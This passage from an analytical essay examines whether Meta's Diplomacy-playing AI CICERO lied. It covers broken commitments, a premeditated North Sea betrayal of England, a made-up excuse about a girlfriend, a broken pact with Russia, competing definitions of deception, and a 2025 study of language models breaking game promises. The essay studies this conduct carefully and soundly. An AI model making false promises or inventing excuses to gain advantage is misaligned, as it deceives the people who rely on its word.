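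The markings show that lying and breaking a commitment are different things. In a sample from four games, experts judged 16 messages from human players to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of them as lies. In one of the other 13, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its reply as true, and later moved into Burgundy. If France marked the reply honestly, it changed its plan afterward without telling Germany. Meta explains CICERO's broken promises the same way.

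The senders had also marked 72 other messages in the sample as lies, but the experts did not consider them lies. Many human lies are about relationships, which are hard to check against orders.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than CICERO. Their data support this for broken commitments about moves, when those are counted per message. The comparison is incomplete for lies, because people could say which of their own messages were lies and CICERO could not.

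### Persuasion

A deceptive message helps its sender only if the recipient acts on it, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how often messages changed people's orders. They counted a success when a player suggested a move that the recipient had not been planning and the recipient then ordered it.

CICERO and people both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People's suggestions to each other succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for CICERO's suggestions to people. CICERO was harder to persuade than people were, accepting 8.6% of people's suggestions and 7.0% of those from other CICEROs. The program was more accurate at this task, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

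Players who distrust a machine are less likely to follow its suggestions, so the lower rate may not mean that CICERO argued badly. CICERO also tended to propose moves that its planner already considered fairly likely. A suggestion could not count as a success if the player was already planning the move, but it may still have counted as an attempt, which would have lowered CICERO's success rate.

### The case against CICERO

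Park and colleagues studied transcripts from Meta's own games and called CICERO "an expert liar". They argue that a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. They give examples in which, they say, CICERO failed each of these conditions.

The most serious example Park and colleagues give comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO and Germany discussed an attack on the North Sea, and CICERO then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. It then told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England believed it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because CICERO had planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England.

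In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of military units and soon after proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to betray it.

The last example doesn't involve moves. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have made the player trust CICERO more.

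The examples show that CICERO could mislead people, but not how often it did. At the 0.76% rate Wongkamjan and colleagues found, it would have broken about 40 commitments in the 5,277 messages it sent in Meta's league, or about one per game. A reader of the transcripts would find many broken promises even if CICERO broke fewer per message than people did.

Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped CICERO win the game it played as France, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They do not compare this result with how an honest CICERO would have done, and its tactics alone might have been enough to win.

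### Meta's defence

Meta's researchers described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", a phrase that Park and colleagues quote. Mike Lewis made a stronger claim on Twitter, writing that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". In the Reddit session, a researcher posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff agreed and said the team could see this from CICERO's plans.

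Some press coverage left out the qualifications. Vice wrote that CICERO does not lie and that its designers had made it totally honest. Noam Brown was more careful: Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans at a classic board game* quotes him as saying that deception "exists on a spectrum" and that the team filtered out the most extreme forms.

CICERO's defenders claim that its messages matched its plans when it sent them, and that it broke promises because its plans later changed.

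The first claim is not true of every message. In Meta's tests, some messages did not fit the plan, and the filter missed about a third of them. Another researcher posting as MetaAI_Official said the filter removed "the most egregious cases", which implies that others got through. CICERO also invented personal details, such as the girlfriend, that did not come from any plan.

The second claim fits CICERO's design, because CICERO recalculated its plan whenever the conversation changed. But this design shows only that a change of plan could have caused a broken promise. To know whether it did in a particular game, one would need to see the plan CICERO held when it made the promise.

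### Was the promise to England premeditated?

Park and colleagues' argument about the North Sea depends on CICERO having already decided to attack England when it made its promise. The earlier messages to Germany are evidence of this, but not proof. CICERO had first asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea. The intent did not control what the dialogue model asked, so CICERO could ask even a hostile question without having a settled plan.

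Even if CICERO was planning an attack when it wrote to Germany, it kept no record that it had agreed to one. It could have switched to supporting England, written to England on that basis, and then returned to the attack.

| Possible explanation | Plan when CICERO first wrote to Germany | Plan when it wrote to England | Plan when it wrote to Germany again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise was false from the start | Attack | Attack | Attack |
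| CICERO changed its plan twice | Attack | Support England | Attack |
| CICERO changed its plan once | Support England | Support England | Attack |

The order of the messages therefore does not rule out a change of plan, although Park and colleagues claim it does. Still, the defence works only if CICERO's plan was friendly to England just when it wrote to England, even though its messages to Germany before and after were hostile to England. It is at least as plausible that CICERO made a false promise and the filter missed it.

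The promise may also have been about a later turn. To keep it in the turn it was made, CICERO would have had to order its support before knowing whether anyone was attacking the North Sea. If the promise was for a later turn, CICERO might have had no plan for that turn, and its filter would not have checked the promise.

"Premeditated" means more than making a false promise. Park and colleagues write that CICERO planned "to build a fake alliance" so that its victim would leave themselves undefended. In the published design, the planner chose orders and proposals but did not plan a series of messages to different players. It had no step for deciding to deceive England now to help Germany attack later.

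The value filter did give CICERO a limited way to benefit from a false message. If the dialogue model happened to write a false promise and the other filters did not remove it, the value filter could favour the promise because it would leave England less prepared. The value filter did not cause the dialogue model to write false promises.

In CICERO's published design, the value filter explicitly predicted what orders the recipient would give after each candidate message, but not what the recipient would believe. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites CICERO as an example of an agent that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent, which does not fit that design.

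### What counts as a lie?

Park and colleagues give the traditional definition of lying as saying something you believe is false because you intend the listener to believe it. A promise can be a lie in this sense if the speaker does not intend to keep it. People disagree about whether CICERO had beliefs or intentions in the human sense, but one can at least compare each message with the orders CICERO was planning when it sent the message.

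Under a second definition, a player deceives others by keeping the same hidden goal throughout and giving them false information to achieve it. A player who honestly changes plans does not meet this definition. CICERO always tried to maximise its own score, but that goal is too general to separate honest messages from dishonest ones. The relevant goal would have to be more specific, such as attacking England.

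Park and colleagues call an AI system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others to promote some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, the system does not need beliefs or goals of its own.

| Case | False statement of present intention | Stable hidden goal | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to defend England | Yes, if CICERO was planning to attack when it wrote | Yes, if it planned to attack throughout | Yes, if part of a pattern |
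| Pact with Russia | No, if the plan changed later | No, if the plan changed later | Yes, if part of a pattern |
| Girlfriend excuse | No, since it was not about a plan | No known goal behind it | Unclear, since it may have had no effect on the game |
| Silence about an attack | No | No, since CICERO said nothing false | Yes, if it left the victim with a false belief |

The girlfriend excuse was obviously false, but it is hard to say whether it was a lie. CICERO had no information about a girlfriend, so it did not believe the opposite of what it said. Park and colleagues also mention the philosopher Roy Sorensen's broader definition of lying as "asserting what one does not believe". The excuse would count as a lie under that definition if CICERO was capable of asserting anything.

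Park and colleagues write that CICERO's goal in the girlfriend message was to win by building trust, but CICERO's design gives little support for this. Its dialogue model had learned to write like the people in recorded games, who often explain their absences. CICERO's false excuse that it had not seen an ally's message in time fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception better, because the excuse often kept the ally cooperating.

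The effect-based definition is useful for deciding whether to rely on an AI system, because a false belief can do the same harm whatever produced it. But if the definition were applied to single cases, France would count as a deceiver for moving into Burgundy even if it had meant its promise. Park and colleagues avoid this by requiring a systematic pattern, which a few selected examples are not enough to establish. They would need to show that CICERO regularly caused false beliefs and benefited from them.

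Their two conditions for an honest commitment are stricter than their definition of deception. The second requires the player to keep the promise, so even a player who openly withdrew a promise before the deadline would fail it. Most people would probably accept that someone can honestly change plans, at least with a good reason and enough warning.

Some critics of Meta accept that every message about the North Sea could have been true when CICERO sent it, but they reject this as a standard of honesty. They judge honesty by how CICERO's words and actions together affected the other player. An intention that can change every few seconds is also of little use to anyone relying on it. Meta AI says CICERO could reassure an ally about its intentions, but the ally also wants to know what CICERO will do when the turn ends.

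CICERO's broken promises are a good reason not to call it trustworthy, but a weaker reason to call it a liar. Unreliability and dishonesty can do the same damage but need different fixes. A better filter could stop more false promises, but it would do nothing about promises that were true when CICERO made them and that it later abandoned.

The evidence does not show whether CICERO lied to England under the traditional definition of lying. It shows that CICERO made at least one false statement, but not that it planned its deceptions.

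### What the logs could show

Records of CICERO's intents could help show whether it lied. For each message, researchers would need the planned orders that the dialogue model received, the time, and the orders CICERO finally gave. If the intent behind the promise to England included an attack on the North Sea, the promise was false when CICERO sent it, but if the intent included support for England, CICERO changed its plan later.

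With such records for all 40 league games, researchers could count the broken promises in each group. They could also check whether CICERO's plans tended to become friendly just before it wrote to a player and hostile again afterwards. That pattern would be a serious problem for Meta's defence even if each message matched CICERO's plan at the time.

Park and colleagues worked from transcripts, which contain the messages but not the intents. Bakhtin and colleagues published an archive of the data behind their figures and tables, but it is unclear from the description whether the archive includes intents. To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded CICERO's intents before negotiation began. A researcher could use these to tell whether CICERO started a turn with a hostile plan, but not whether it still had that plan when it made a promise several minutes later.

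Meta also released CICERO's code and models, so researchers could give it the North Sea conversation again and look at its plan just before the promise. Because CICERO chooses partly at random, they would have to repeat this many times. If it planned to attack in 95 of 100 runs, the original promise was probably false, but the test could not prove what happened in the original game.

Intents contain only moves, so they could not show why CICERO mentioned a girlfriend, why it gave Russia a particular explanation for the attack, or what the recipient believed.

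### Tracking the promises of language models

In 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy* tested how well general-purpose language models with no special training for the game kept their promises. The models received a written description of the board, negotiated with the other players and chose their own orders.

The test covered four models, with eight games for each. The model being tested always played France. One copy of another language model, GPT-4o, looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types:

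- Defence promises, such as agreeing not to attack
- Neutrality promises, such as agreeing not to interfere
- Offence promises, such as agreeing to a joint attack
- Support promises, such as agreeing to support another player's unit

If a message seemed to contain several promises, the test used the one that GPT-4o was most confident about. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared that promise with France's next orders. It counted the promise as broken if the orders violated it directly or indirectly, or if France failed to act on it.

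| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51% |

The table gives the share of promises each model broke. The totals for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are estimates based on how often each model made each type of promise and how often it broke them. Kimi-K2 made more offence promises than the others, but this explains little of its high total, because Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises with Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix of types.

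All four models broke offence and support promises most often. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models had some understanding of which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to keep. A player can keep a neutrality promise by doing nothing, but a support promise requires one exact order.

Some of these failures were probably mistakes. In the study's main benchmark, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were a particular problem. A model that tried to support an ally but wrote an impossible order might appear to have betrayed it.

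The judging was also uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o's judgments under different settings matched 84% of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The same model can repeat its errors across settings, so this check does not show how often people would have agreed with GPT-4o.

The language models' rates of 35% to 51% are shares of promises, while CICERO's 0.76% is a share of all its messages to people, including greetings, questions and small talk, so we can't conclude from these figures that CICERO was far more honest. If one in ten of those messages contained a promise that the program could check, CICERO broke 7.6% of such promises. If only one in fifty did, it broke 38%.

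The tests also looked for different things. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program searched for a specific missing order, whereas GPT-4o could count an indirect violation of a vague promise. The language models mostly played against other language models and had three rounds of negotiation per turn, while CICERO had ten minutes to negotiate with people.

A fair comparison would use the same judge for both sets of games and count broken promises as a share of all promises. Researchers could also check the private diary in which each language model recorded its strategy during the game. If a model wrote that it would attack Germany and then promised Germany peace, that would be much stronger evidence of a lie than the broken promise alone. However, a model's written reasoning does not always match what leads to its actions.
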